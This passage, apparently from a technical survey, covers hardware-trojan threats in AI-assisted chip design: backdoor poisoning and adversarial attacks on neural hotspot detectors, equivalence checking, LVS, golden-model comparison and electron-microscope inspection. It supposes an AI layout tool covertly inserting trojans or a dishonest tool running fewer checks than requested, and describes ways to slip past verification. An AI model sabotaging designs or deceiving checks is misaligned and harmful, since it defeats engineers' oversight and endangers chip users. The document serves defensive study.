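*Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studies a dishonest supplier who sells a flawed block to a company that checks it with a neural network. The researchers created 10,403 small layout clips and trained two networks. They then added assist features, tiny shapes that normally help neighbouring shapes print properly, to defective clips. All the additions obeyed the design rules, and on average they covered at most 0.5% of a clip's area.

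The smaller network then passed up to 99.7% of the defective clips it had previously caught. The larger one passed 85.5% or 93.3%, depending on the method. But some of the added shapes repaired the defect. Simulation showed that 77–87% of the clips that newly passed were still defective. Counting only those clips, an attacker who knows how the network works succeeds about 84% of the time against the smaller network and 66% against the larger.

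Neither network was good enough for sign-off, since both missed more than a quarter of the defective clips even without an attack. Better accuracy may not solve the problem, because a network with over 90% accuracy on another set of layouts was also vulnerable in a more limited test. Retraining helped more. After the researchers twice added altered clips with correct labels to the training data, attacks on the smaller network succeeded 37.2% of the time, and its normal accuracy did not fall.

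#### Poisoning the training data

An employee could poison the training data before anyone trains the network. In *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD*, Liu, Tan and colleagues added 7,586 poisoned layout clips to about 177,000 clean ones. Each poisoned clip was a good layout with one extra metal shape that obeyed the design rules and did not affect the circuit. The network learned to treat that shape as a sign of a good layout. When the researchers added the shape to defective test clips, the network passed 97% of them.

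The poisoning is hard to notice because every training label is correct. Simulating all the poisoned clips again would confirm that they print well. The network also remains accurate on layouts without the extra shape, so an ordinary accuracy test would not expose the problem.

*Bias Busters* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that works even if the defender doesn't know which shape the attacker chose. The defender makes many slightly altered copies of each training clip and simulates them to get correct labels. A change of a few nanometres can turn a good pattern into a bad one, so some copies of poisoned clips become defective while keeping the extra shape. From these copies, the network learns that the shape doesn't indicate whether a pattern is good.

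With 500 copies per clip, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 1% on the larger of two networks and from 81% to 3% on the smaller. Accuracy on clean layouts stayed the same or improved. The test included only 106 defective clips with the extra shape, so the 1% and 3% figures each amount to a handful of clips at most.

Preparing the copies is also slow. Each one took about 0.9 seconds, so making 500 copies of each of the 22,194 training clips would occupy a single processor thread for 115 days. Making 25 copies of each would take less than six days, and 25 was enough to raise the larger network's detection of poisoned defects from 16% to 95%.

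#### Later detectors

In *Robustify ML-Based Lithography Hotspot Detectors*, Pan, Chang and colleagues defended against a stronger attack that can remove existing assist features as well as add new ones. Their training method makes the network less sensitive to changes only where the design rules would let an attacker make them. It reduced the attack's average success rate by 53.9% compared with an undefended network, so a substantial share of attacks still worked.

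*Interpretable CNN-Based Lithographic Hotspot Detection Through Error Marker Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the 2019 study, describes a detector that also shows where it expects a defect. The paper reports that earlier networks often based their decisions on parts of the layout far from the real defect. That may help explain why an irrelevant shape could mislead them. The new network first predicts the defective area, then uses that prediction to decide whether the clip contains a hotspot. It caught 99.78% of hotspots and raised false alarms on 5.29% of good clips. The study measured accuracy and the quality of the explanations, but not resistance to attack.

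On a layout of a million clips with 1,000 real hotspots, those rates would mean about two missed defects and 53,000 false alarms. A team could simulate every flagged clip and still skip about 95% of the simulation work. But an attacker would try to keep defects from being flagged, so the team should also simulate a random sample of the clips that passed. If an attacker had hidden 300 defects, a 1% sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

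All these attacks work only where a network replaces simulation. They would most likely produce a batch of chips that fail at the factory, which is expensive but obvious. A wire that prints just well enough to pass the factory's tests is more dangerous for a user.

### Deliberate early failure

A reliability trojan deliberately uses the same wear mechanisms. It may need no extra gates, because ordinary use gradually triggers it and the payload is the failure itself. Basu and colleagues' weakened power grid is a layout-stage example, because the remaining links had to carry more current. If half the links at one point in the grid are removed and the rest share the load equally, the current density in each remaining link doubles and its expected lifetime falls to a quarter.

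A voltage-drop check caught that change, but a more careful saboteur would weaken many places slightly and keep each within its limit. The result could look the same as an aggressive optimiser's layout. Someone at the foundry could also make wires thinner or change the oxide after sign-off.

### Processors that silently compute wrong results

Operators of large computer fleets already find many faulty chips that passed factory tests. The most troubling ones cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but gives a wrong answer. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) lists temporary disturbances, small manufacturing defects and undiscovered design bugs among the causes, and notes that Meta, Google and Alibaba still see such errors despite extensive testing.

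*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's own figures. It estimates that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, compared with an industry target of 100–500. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would contain around ten of them. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and newer platforms were not clearly better than older ones.

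A known faulty processor produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. Such errors can depend on the data, voltage, clock speed and temperature at that moment. Factories can rarely test each chip for more than a few minutes, so they can easily miss such errors.

Google returned fewer than 10% of the faulty chips to their makers, choosing those that seemed most worth investigating. The makers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of them. Another 29% failed tests that they had once passed, so they had deteriorated in use even though the makers had stressed them with heat and high voltage before sale. Mitra and colleagues do not attribute the failures to normal aging, because they usually came long before the end of a chip's expected life.

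None of this is evidence against AI layout tools. The estimate of 5,000 covers manufacturing defects and excludes chips replaced because of design bugs, and the data do not separate AI-made layouts from human-made ones. But they show how a chip with too little margin could pass testing. It might work correctly on the maker's test bench and give wrong answers only when it is hot, under heavy load and low on voltage.

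Every chip made from a weak layout has the same weak spot, so failures should cluster there, unlike failures from random manufacturing defects. The chips that the factory happened to make least well should fail first. Someone has to locate the fault in many failed chips to notice the cluster, but Google replaces most failed chips instead, because a full diagnosis can take several months and many engineers.

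## What equivalence checking proves about a layout

If a layout tool writes a hidden gate into both the layout and the final netlist, LVS misses it because the two match. Equivalence checking can expose the gate by comparing the netlist with the RTL. It covers every possible input, while simulation tries only some. But the proof covers only logic, and it depends on sound RTL, the right files and a working checker.

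### One proof for every input

The checker first pairs the inputs, outputs and registers of the two circuits. *EquivFusion* (2026), an equivalence-checking tool, pairs inputs and outputs by name and stops with an error if their number, names or types differ.

Paired registers let the checker compare the two circuits over a single clock cycle. It treats the current value of each register as an extra input and the next value as an extra output. If both circuits start in the same state, and equal current values always lead to equal next values, the circuits will agree on every cycle.

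The checker then gives both circuits the same inputs and joins each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which produces a 1 only when its two inputs differ. An OR gate combines the results into one signal. Engineers call this arrangement a miter. As Zhu, Shi and colleagues explain in *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026), the checker must then determine whether that signal can ever be 1. It uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample that engineers can simulate. If it proves that none exist, the circuits are equivalent.

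Suppose the reference circuit computes y = (a AND b) OR c. Someone adds a trigger that flips the output when a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1:

| a | b | c | Reference | Altered circuit | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

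The solver does not need to go through the rows. If t is the trigger condition, the altered output is y XOR t, so the miter computes:

y XOR (y XOR t) = t = a AND (NOT b) AND c

For t to be 1, a must be 1, b must be 0 and c must be 1, which is the counterexample.

The same reasoning works for a wider trigger. *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a public benchmark trojan that fires on one specific 128-bit input. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, but the solver can deduce every bit because all 128 must match at once. Proving that the rest of the two circuits agree is harder.

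Equivalence checking can expose a trojan even if it triggers only after a long countdown. The trojan's counter needs flip-flops that have no counterpart in the RTL. In a one-cycle check, the solver can assign these unmatched flip-flops any value, including the one that triggers the trojan.

Some optimisations move registers across logic, so the register pairs no longer exist. Engineers then need a sequential check, which *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) defines as a miter of two complete state machines, including their starting states. This check is usually harder because the solver must also work out which states the machines can reach.

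### When the solver gives no answer

A solver can also run out of time, and Zhu and colleagues give two main reasons. Synthesis may restructure a circuit so heavily that few internal points still correspond, which leaves the solver without intermediate steps. Circuits with many XOR gates are also difficult, because the output of an XOR gate can't be determined until both inputs are known, whereas a single 0 input determines the output of an AND gate. Encryption circuits, which are among the blocks that most need a proof, contain many XOR gates and can therefore be among the hardest to check.

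Zhu and colleagues treat XOR gates as equations. If p = a XOR b and q = p XOR b, substituting the first equation into the second gives q = a, without trying any values. They combined this method with a better alignment of the two circuits. One general-purpose solver then settled 1,723 of their test problems within an hour each, up from 1,530. An engine built for equivalence checking solved 1,735 either way, but took about a third of the time with the new method.

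These results are encouraging for ordinary blocks, but a block whose check times out remains unproved. Engineers sometimes simplify a large circuit so that the check can finish. Polian, Becker and Regazzoni warn in *Trojans in Early Design Steps* that this may also remove the trojan from the circuit being checked.

### From RTL to drawn shapes

Equivalence checking compares the netlist with the RTL, and LVS compares the layout with the netlist. Together, they check the layout against the RTL indirectly.

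Polian and colleagues sort trojans by the description in which they first appear. A comparison can expose a trojan only if one of the two descriptions is still clean:

| Where the trojan enters | Last clean description | Comparison that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | None | None; people must review the specification |
| RTL | Specification | RTL with specification |
| Synthesis | RTL | Netlist with RTL |
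| Placement and routing | Netlist | Layout with netlist |
| Foundry | Layout | Finished chip with the approved design |

They call layout-stage trojans "perhaps the least problematic threat", because LVS programs are efficient and design companies already use them widely. That judgement depends on the netlist staying clean. A layout tool also writes a new netlist after routing, so it could insert the trojan there too. The trojan would then belong in the synthesis row of the table, and only a comparison with the RTL or a clean earlier netlist would reveal it.

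Together, equivalence checking and LVS catch any logic added by a layout tool that can change a compared output or the next value of a compared register, however rarely its trigger fires. Neither simulation nor measures of empty space can guarantee this. The guarantee assumes that the RTL is sound, that both checkers work correctly, and that engineers prove the netlist after routing equivalent to the RTL and use LVS to compare that same netlist with the file they send to the foundry.

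Small procedural gaps break the chain. Many teams check equivalence after synthesis, but that proof does not cover the layout tool's later edits. The configuration for the AES block in Silicon Sprint's course left equivalence checking off, so its clean LVS result covered only the second half of the chain. Basu and colleagues' two-netlist attack gives each check a different netlist. Engineers can guard against it by comparing cryptographic hashes of the files to confirm that both checks used the same netlist.

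### Trojans in the RTL

The chain cannot expose a trojan already in the RTL. Polian and colleagues consider such trojans harder to find than those added later, because specifications are often incomplete and engineers do much of the review by hand.

*An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance* (Hallman, Landoll et al.) notes that a complete and independent model of a block would make it possible to prove that the block's RTL contains no functional trojan. Such models exist for a few important designs, including some processors based on the open RISC-V instruction set, but they are usually too expensive to write for anything else.

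Hallman and colleagues scanned RTL for suspicious patterns, such as a counter that switches on a function at a certain value. On 90 designs, many containing trojans, their program raised fewer than 100 false alarms about triggers in total, but it missed the trojans in 10 designs. In tests that the Aerospace Corporation prepared for its own evaluation, it found only one of nine.

Most of the missed trojans counted routine control events, as legitimate circuits often do, so a scan that flagged every such counter would raise too many false alarms. A clean scan therefore rules out some familiar kinds of trojan, but it is much weaker than an equivalence proof.

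### Behaviour that nobody specified

A trojan can also hide in cases where the designers left the output unspecified. In RTL, they may write X for a value that does not matter. For instance, a two-bit code might have only three valid settings, so the designers write X as the output for the fourth. The synthesis tool can then use whichever value gives a smaller circuit, and an equivalence checker can accept either one.

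Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, showed that an attacker can exploit this freedom to leak information without violating the specification, and demonstrated such trojans in an encryption processor, a communication controller and a bus, the shared wiring that connects blocks on a chip. Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, argue that nobody can fully specify a complex modern design, so some such openings will always remain.

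Basu and colleagues think the danger from X values is smaller in commercial work. Companies normally avoid X assignments in RTL because they make RTL and gate-level simulations disagree, and simple code-checking programs flag them. They say a trojan of this kind escapes an equivalence checker only if someone has set the checker to ignore such cases.

Both arguments can be right, because "unspecified" can mean missing from the specification or left open by the RTL. A specification may not define what the data wires of a bus carry between transfers, but the RTL still gives those wires a definite value. If a layout tool changes that value, the equivalence check against the RTL will fail, although the check would pass if the same change were made in the RTL itself. A layout tool can therefore exploit only cases that the RTL leaves open, and engineers can remove most of that freedom by using a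 trusted netlist from synthesis as the reference. Synthesis has already chosen a gate for every case, so the netlist contains no X values.

Fern's remedy uses the same kind of solver as equivalence checking. Engineers name a signal and a condition under which its value should not matter. The solver then looks for a case where the condition holds but changing the signal still changes an important output. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions*, by Dai and Yavuz, addresses unspecified steps between the states of a controller. Their method explores which states the circuit can reach and does not need a trusted design for comparison.

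### Circuits that leave the logic unchanged

An added circuit can legitimately pass an equivalence check if it never changes the result in the logic model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares*, built trojans that act only when two internal signals are both 1, which cannot happen while the circuit works correctly. The check therefore finds the circuits equivalent, even when the RTL contains no unspecified cases.

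On a real chip, a physical disturbance can give a signal the wrong value, and the supposedly impossible combination may then occur. The researchers showed that such a trojan could then leak secret data. Synthesis programs removed the trojan as redundant logic only some of the time. The equivalence proof is still correct, because it assumes that every gate works as described.

Perez and Pagliarini's key-leaking oscillator leaves the logic unchanged in a simpler way, by reading key bits without affecting any output or register of the encryption core. If a layout tool added such an oscillator to both the layout and the final netlist, LVS would pass, and an equivalence checker that compared only outputs and registers would find no difference. But design programs commonly warn about closed loops of gates, and a short script can list cells that feed neither an output nor a register.

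Many of the problems described earlier require no change to the netlist. Coupling between neighbouring wires, a deliberately slowed path and a weakened power grid all leave the Boolean functions unchanged. The charge that triggers A2 is not a Boolean value. Timing and voltage-drop analysis cover some of these effects, but a longer equivalence run would not detect any of them.

An equivalence checker usually reads a library cell's function, such as a two-input AND, from a library file instead of deriving it from the cell's transistors. LVS can compare the transistors inside each cell, but engineers can also set it to treat a cell or memory as a black box and compare only the pins. In that case, a cell with altered contents can pass both checks. Running LVS at the transistor level against a trusted library removes most of this risk, and engineers need to verify each version of the library only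 once.

Polian and colleagues worry less about analogue blocks, which teams often exempt from LVS. They consider these blocks poor places for trojans and small enough for people to inspect. That seems reasonable for a simple voltage sensor, but less so for a large memory from an outside supplier.

### Independence of the checker

Either a wrong netlist or a wrong result from the checker can hide a trojan. According to Basu and colleagues, a trojan inserted during logic synthesis can escape equivalence checking only if the synthesis tool and the checker work together to hide it. Polian and colleagues write that an intruder in a company's network could stop the verification program from running.

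An honest mistake can also affect both programs. In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) used language-model agents to rewrite ABC, an open-source synthesis program with about 1.2 million lines of code in their version. The agents edited the source code, compiled it and tested the new program on benchmark circuits. ABC's own equivalence engine checked the resulting circuits, and the system rejected any edit that produced a mismatch.

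This filter catches ordinary errors, and each agent could edit only its assigned folders. But Yu and Ren explain that the parts of ABC share data structures, so a small edit can have unexpected effects elsewhere. An edit that made both the synthesis code and the checker misread the same kind of gate could pass the filter. Yu and Ren do not report such a failure. Engineers could reduce the risk by checking every new version with an untouched copy of ABC and with an unrelated program.

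A separate program is not fully independent if it relies on the same inputs. Two checkers from different vendors will make the same mistake if both read a library file that describes a cell incorrectly, or a list of register pairs that an AI agent has altered. The layout agent should therefore not control those files or the timing constraints.

Basu and colleagues suggest running tools from two vendors, since the two are highly unlikely to insert the same fault. If the results disagree, engineers know that they need to investigate, even though they do not know which result to trust.

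*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes equivalence solvers that record each step of a proof in a standard format, or return "unknown" when they cannot finish. A much smaller program can then verify the steps, so engineers do not have to trust the complicated search that found them. The result still applies only to the formula that the solver received. If another program mistranslated a gate when producing that formula, the proof could be valid but would be about a different circuit.

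### Checking for leaks without a clean reference

Engineers who suspect the RTL can test it against security rules instead of against another circuit. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes two such methods. In property checking, engineers write a rule, such as "user software can never write to this register", and a program looks for any behaviour that breaks it. In information-flow checking, they name a secret source and a forbidden destination, and the program looks for any path that data could take from one to the other. Information-flow checking found an unauthorised path from sensitive AES registers to a place that software could read.

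An information-flow check can use the same construction as an equivalence check. Engineers make two copies of one circuit and give them the same inputs but different keys. They then join the outputs with XOR gates:

leak = output(key₁, input) XOR output(key₂, input)

If "leak" can be 1, the key affects that output. The rule does not specify a trigger, so it can find a trojan that nobody anticipated. But some outputs, such as an encrypted message, should depend on the key, so engineers must exclude them from the rule. They need a more precise rule to detect a trojan that leaks the key through one of those outputs.

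Many of these tools use bounded model checking, which examines only a fixed number of clock cycles. Basu and colleagues tested it on several known trojans. It needed four cycles to find the leaks in either of two AES designs. Five cycles were not enough for the trojans in a small processor, which needed more than 100. Roy and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that an attacker can exploit this limit with a counter that keeps the trojan inactive for hours.

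A dishonest tool could also check fewer cycles than engineers requested. Basu and colleagues suggest adding a known violation that appears only at the last requested cycle. If the tool reports no violation, engineers know it stopped early.

Some methods avoid the cycle limit. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) compares two runs of the same design. The method applies to accelerators (blocks built for one kind of calculation) whose results should depend only on the current input. Two runs with different histories should give the same answer for the same input, so a difference can reveal a trigger of any length. The method does not yet cover processors, whose results normally depend on earlier instructions.

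The main weakness of all these checks is that someone has to choose the rules. Hu, Li and colleagues note that the quality of the rules largely determines the outcome, and that rules about secrecy can miss a trojan that only stops the chip. At a 2015 conference, organisers challenged engineers to make changes that a high-quality set of formal checks would miss. Semiconductor Engineering's *Hardware Trojans and the Problem of Trust in Integrated Circuits* reports that this was relatively easy when the change was malicious.

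### The VeriChat demonstration

AI can help engineers write the rules and run the tools. In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers questions about hardware security and runs open-source checking programs. To demonstrate it, they planted a trojan in the RTL of an AES S-box. After a particular sequence of three bytes, the trojan leaked an eight-bit key through a status output, one bit per clock cycle. Random bytes had about a 6 in 100 million chance of triggering it in each cycle.

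A user uploaded the file and asked for a full analysis. VeriChat found no syntax errors, but synthesis produced seven flip-flops that an ordinary S-box would not need. The language model wrote a simulation that supplied the exact trigger, and the key appeared at the status output. The model then wrote rules for a bounded model checker. The first two sets were too broad or failed for other reasons, but with the third, the checker reported a violation of the intended secrecy rule.

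The demonstration shows that one assistant can take an investigation from a general question to a working simulation of a leak, but it is weak evidence about unknown trojans. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out that the same team designed, planted and found this one. One of the surplus registers was also named "trojan_armed", which made the task easier.

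The final rule covered the eight cycles after the known trigger sequence, so the model had already found the trojan when it wrote the rule. A harder test would check that the status output never depends on the key, and would use a design with neutral names and a trojan from another team.

The reported violation also came at step 1 of the check, which seems too early for three bytes to have arrived in sequence. The solver may have started from register values that a real reset would not produce. The simulation still supports the finding, because sending the bytes in order led to the leak.

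Saha and colleagues worked on RTL, so their assistant addresses the case of a bad reference design. It did not examine a layout, so an engineer would still need equivalence checking and LVS to confirm that the final layout matches the clean RTL.

### Leaving an untrusted tool no room

*Synthesis of trustable ICs using untrusted CAD tools* (Potkonjak, 2010) proposed restricting the tool beforehand, whereas all the checks above search for unwanted logic after a tool could have added it. The designer specifies the circuit so tightly that the tool has "no room" to add malicious circuitry. The untrusted tool does the difficult optimisation, and the designer writes very simple trusted programs to modify the specification and check the results.

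Some of Basu and colleagues' trojans in high-level synthesis ran on adders and multipliers that the original design left idle in certain clock cycles. A specification that gave every unit useful work in every cycle would leave no idle units for such trojans to use, although the chip might use more power or the specification might take much longer to write.

The approach relies on a layout being easier to check than to produce. Finding good positions for 24,000 gates is a difficult search, but a simple comparison can confirm that the gates and connections are unchanged. If engineers forbid the layout tool to change the netlist, they do not need a SAT solver to check for changes.

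A complete ban is usually too strict, because layout tools need buffers and stronger gates to meet timing limits. Engineers could allow a short list of changes instead. For the AES block, a small program could:

- remove the buffers and join the wires on either side of them;
- remove the protective diodes and filler cells;
- treat stronger and weaker versions of a gate as the same gate;
- compare what remains with the original netlist.

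Any other difference would need an explanation. This comparison would reject an added oscillator or a pair of redundant gates even though neither changes the logic function. It would also reject legitimate restructuring of the logic, so some circuits might be larger or slower. The program would need a trusted list of cells that are really buffers, diodes and fillers.

Potkonjak's method still does not control where the tool puts the permitted cells or how it draws the wires, so it works much better against hidden logic than against leakage or early wear.

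### Accepting only block positions from the AI

A company could give an AI tool even less freedom by accepting only the positions of large blocks from it. The AI would receive the netlist and return a list of coordinates, as AlphaChip's neural network does. A trusted program would check that every block appears once, fits inside the outline and does not overlap another. An independent layout tool would then place the standard cells, build the clock network and route the wires.

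Under this arrangement, the AI cannot add gates or write a false netlist, because a list of coordinates contains no cells or commands. The independent tool could still add something, so its output needs the full chain of checks. The company also can no longer use AI agents for timing repairs and late edits, which may be much of the reason for having them.

Tool settings are riskier to accept. Polian and colleagues warn that changing a program's default settings may be enough for an attack, and many settings files can also run scripts. If an AI searches for good settings, engineers can limit it to a fixed list of numerical options and reject everything else.

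Poor placement can still cause leaks, hot spots or large gaps near sensitive registers. Engineers can at least inspect a plan with a few dozen blocks by eye and set distance and temperature limits for the most important ones, but they cannot inspect 24,000 gates and their wiring that way.

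## What comparison with a golden model proves

Equivalence checking needs a trusted description of the circuit as its golden model. A trusted layout or chip can also serve as the golden model. A match means something different in each case and depends on the honesty of different people.

### Designs, layouts and chips as references

| Reference | What engineers compare with it | What a match shows | Whom they must trust |
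|---|---|---|---|
| Golden design: RTL or an early netlist | The layout, through equivalence checking and LVS | The layout computes the intended logic | The authors of the design, the cell library and the checking programs |
| Golden layout: the approved GDSII file | Images of a finished chip | The factory made the shapes in the file | Everyone who worked on the layout, the makers of the layout tool, and the laboratory |
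| Golden chip | Other chips, through images or measurements such as power use | The other chips resemble this one | Whoever established that the golden chip is clean |

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues define a golden chip as one known to contain no malicious changes. The standard way to find one is to take a chip apart, photograph each layer and compare the photographs with the layout. This destroys the chip, so engineers have to record its power use or timing beforehand, or assume that neighbouring chips left intact are the same. The golden chip is also only as trustworthy as the layout it was compared with.

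Sometimes a laboratory has no layout file to compare a chip against. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues studied a smart-card chip without one. They used a slow, high-quality image of the chip as the reference and a quick, noisy image as the test, and they edited simulated trojans into the quick image only. If a factory had put the same trojan into every card, it would have been in both images, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

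### Why the layout file cannot clear the layout tool

Suppose an AI layout tool adds a trojan and the design company approves the file. Later, a laboratory inspects a finished chip:

1. A comparison reports only differences between an object and its reference.
2. The laboratory's reference is the approved layout file.
3. Whatever the tool added is in that file.
4. An honest factory makes what the file specifies, so the addition is in the chip too.

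If the AI tool put a trojan in the layout file, the chip will match the file and pass the inspection, even under a better microscope. The match is good evidence that the factory followed the file, but it is no evidence that the tool produced a safe layout.

Engineers can change only the choice of reference. If they use a golden design instead of the layout file, they return to layout-versus-schematic (LVS) and equivalence checking, which can expose added logic but not leakage or early wear.

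Researchers who inspect chips acknowledge this limit. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) assume that the finished design is "benign and free of intentionally inserted Trojans or backdoors", and explicitly exclude subverted design tools, untrusted employees of the design company and malicious blocks from outside suppliers. Vashistha and colleagues likewise suspect only the foundry. These assumptions are sensible for a company worried about its foundry, but they mean that the results are not evidence that an AI-made layout is safe.

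A match can still help someone who suspects the tool. If a chip misbehaves and its shapes match the file, investigators can stop cutting up chips and search the file, which they can copy and analyse with software.

### An independent layout as the reference

A second team could lay out the same netlist with unrelated software and use the result as the golden layout, which would not contain a trojan that the AI tool had added. But two legal layouts of one netlist will normally differ almost everywhere. Ten different cells of equal width can be arranged in a row in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and each order needs different wires. The AES block from the workshop has 24,181 gates spread over many rows.

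A shape-by-shape comparison would therefore report a difference at nearly every cell. A trojan of 30 cells would be lost among tens of thousands of harmless differences, and the comparison would not show which layout was wrong.

The two layouts should still compute the same logic, but engineers hardly need the second one to check the AI-made layout's logic. They could extract a netlist from the AI-made layout and compare it directly with the original netlist, rather than with one extracted from the second layout.

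The second layout is more useful for numerical properties, such as the width of the power wires or the leakage in a simulation. If the AI-made layout had ten times as many delay cells as the independent one, engineers should find out why. The cause might be sabotage or just a different way of meeting the timing limits. A careful saboteur could also keep all of these numbers close to normal.

A company that has a good independent layout could manufacture that one. It would choose the AI-made layout instead because it is smaller or faster, so the shapes in the two layouts have to differ.

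### Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope

The layout file is still the natural reference for checking a factory's work. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a narrow beam of electrons over a surface and builds an image from the signal at each point. It can show much finer detail than an optical microscope, but the cells are at the bottom of the chip, under many layers of metal. To reach them, a laboratory can remove the metal layers one at a time from the front or remove the silicon from the back.

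Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, worked from the back. They milled and etched away silicon until the cells were visible, then photographed them. Their software then took these steps:

1. It joined the small images into one large picture.
2. It read the position and type of every cell from the layout file, then rotated, flipped and stretched these positions to fit the picture.
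3. It cut out the image of each cell.
4. It compared each logic cell with an example of the same type, and searched the places reserved for filler cells for signs of logic.

Vias indicated where there was logic. They are small vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots from the back of the chip. Dust and debris can look like a change, and they caused false alarms at 161 of the 3.4 million cells in the study.

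The microscope took 23 to 53 hours to image each of four chips, and the software took another two to five hours per chip. The areas were small; the most modern chip, a 28-nanometre one, took 36 hours for 0.962 square millimetres. At that rate, one microscope would take about 156 days to image a chip of 100 square millimetres.

Faster scanning gives coarser images. Vashistha and colleagues list imaging times from 6 seconds to more than 265 hours for a die 1.5 millimetres wide. Each image had 2,048 pixels per side. At the fastest setting, one image covered the whole die, so each pixel was about 730 nanometres wide, far too coarse to show a changed transistor. At the slowest setting, each pixel was about 10 nanometres wide.

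Smaller processes also make chips harder to prepare for imaging. In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (2025), DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues ground the silicon of a 10-nanometre chip to less than 5 micrometres thick and removed the rest with a gas. The gas also etched away the transistors but left the insulation around them as an outline. They then removed the wiring one layer at a time with an argon ion beam so that they could photograph each layer with a microscope.

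Even a perfect image of a chip does not match the layout file exactly, because a factory cannot print perfectly sharp corners and edges. Limbecker, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a three-dimensional image of a defective chip with its layout in *A Step Toward Automation in Failure Analysis by FIB-SEM 3D Tomography*. In two of their simpler methods, ordinary deviations from the drawn shapes outweighed the effect of the defect. Comparison software therefore has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can try to keep changes within that tolerance.

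Since the inspection destroys the chip, a company can examine only a sample. If a dishonest factory used altered masks for 5% of the chips, a random sample of ten would include at least one altered chip only about 40% of the time. A trojan in the layout file would be in every chip, but the comparison would still show a match.

### Opposite functions that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues returned to Puschner's images to explain why the original software had missed some replaced cells. The public dataset contains images of the backs of four chips, made in processes from 90 to 28 nanometres, together with anonymised layout files. A red team had replaced a few cells in each design as stand-ins for trojans. The software found every replaced cell in the three older chips but missed three of six in the 28-nanometre chip, either because the images were too poor or because the cells looked too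 similar.

To separate these causes, the researchers averaged away the noise. They aligned up to 50 images of each cell type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but different functions:

score = 1 − matching vias ÷ all vias in both cells

For example, two OR cells of different strengths have 16 vias in total, of which 12 match, so the score is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the patterns are identical.

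| Process | Average score | Pairs that score 0 | Replaced cells found, original method | False alarms | Replaced cells found, new method | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.65 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0.63 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0.63 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Most of the closest pairs of cells have opposite outputs. An inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, can look like a buffer, and an XOR gate can look like an XNOR gate. In the 40-nanometre library, a cell that always outputs 1 has the same via pattern as one that always outputs 0. The paper calls such pairs "invisible inversions".

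Sharper images of the vias cannot distinguish two cells whose via patterns are identical. This answers much of the original question, since the 28-nanometre images were noisier but the cells were also more alike. Other features may still distinguish some of these pairs, and the researchers limit their claim to images of this kind. They expect the problem to get worse in smaller processes, but the dataset contains only one 28-nanometre library and nothing newer.

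The new method missed none of the 24 replaced cells, but the red team had chosen its replacements at random rather than to exploit look-alikes. Dorschel and colleagues therefore tested how often their software would confuse the cells in each library's ten most similar pairs. It usually missed swaps within the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres and the closest pairs at 90 and 40 nanometres. At 65 nanometres, it missed about half of the swaps for two pairs and roughly a fifth or fewer for the other eight. Its 5,000 false alarms there came largely from bright specks misclassified as vias.

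#### A processor without privilege checks

To show what an attacker could do with so few cells, the researchers laid out Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor core, at 65 and 28 nanometres. Both layouts passed DRC and LVS, and simulations with the final wire delays confirmed that they worked. They then acted as an attacker who changes the file on its way to the factory, swapping three XNOR and XOR cells in the 65-nanometre version and two inverters and buffers in the 28-nanometre version.

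After the swaps, the processor treated every program as fully privileged, so any application could read protected memory, including stored keys. The attack needed no new wires because the replacement cells connect at the same points.

Nobody manufactured these processors, so the researchers relied on existing images of the same library cells to conclude that an inspection would miss the swaps. The trojan also has no trigger, so a program that tried to read protected memory without permission would reveal it. A version that stayed hidden until an attacker activated it would need many more changed cells.

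This trick would be much less effective if an AI layout tool used it. The swaps escape inspection because they happen after the last LVS run. If the tool made them during layout, transistor-level LVS and equivalence checking against the RTL would together expose them.

#### Leaving out the look-alikes

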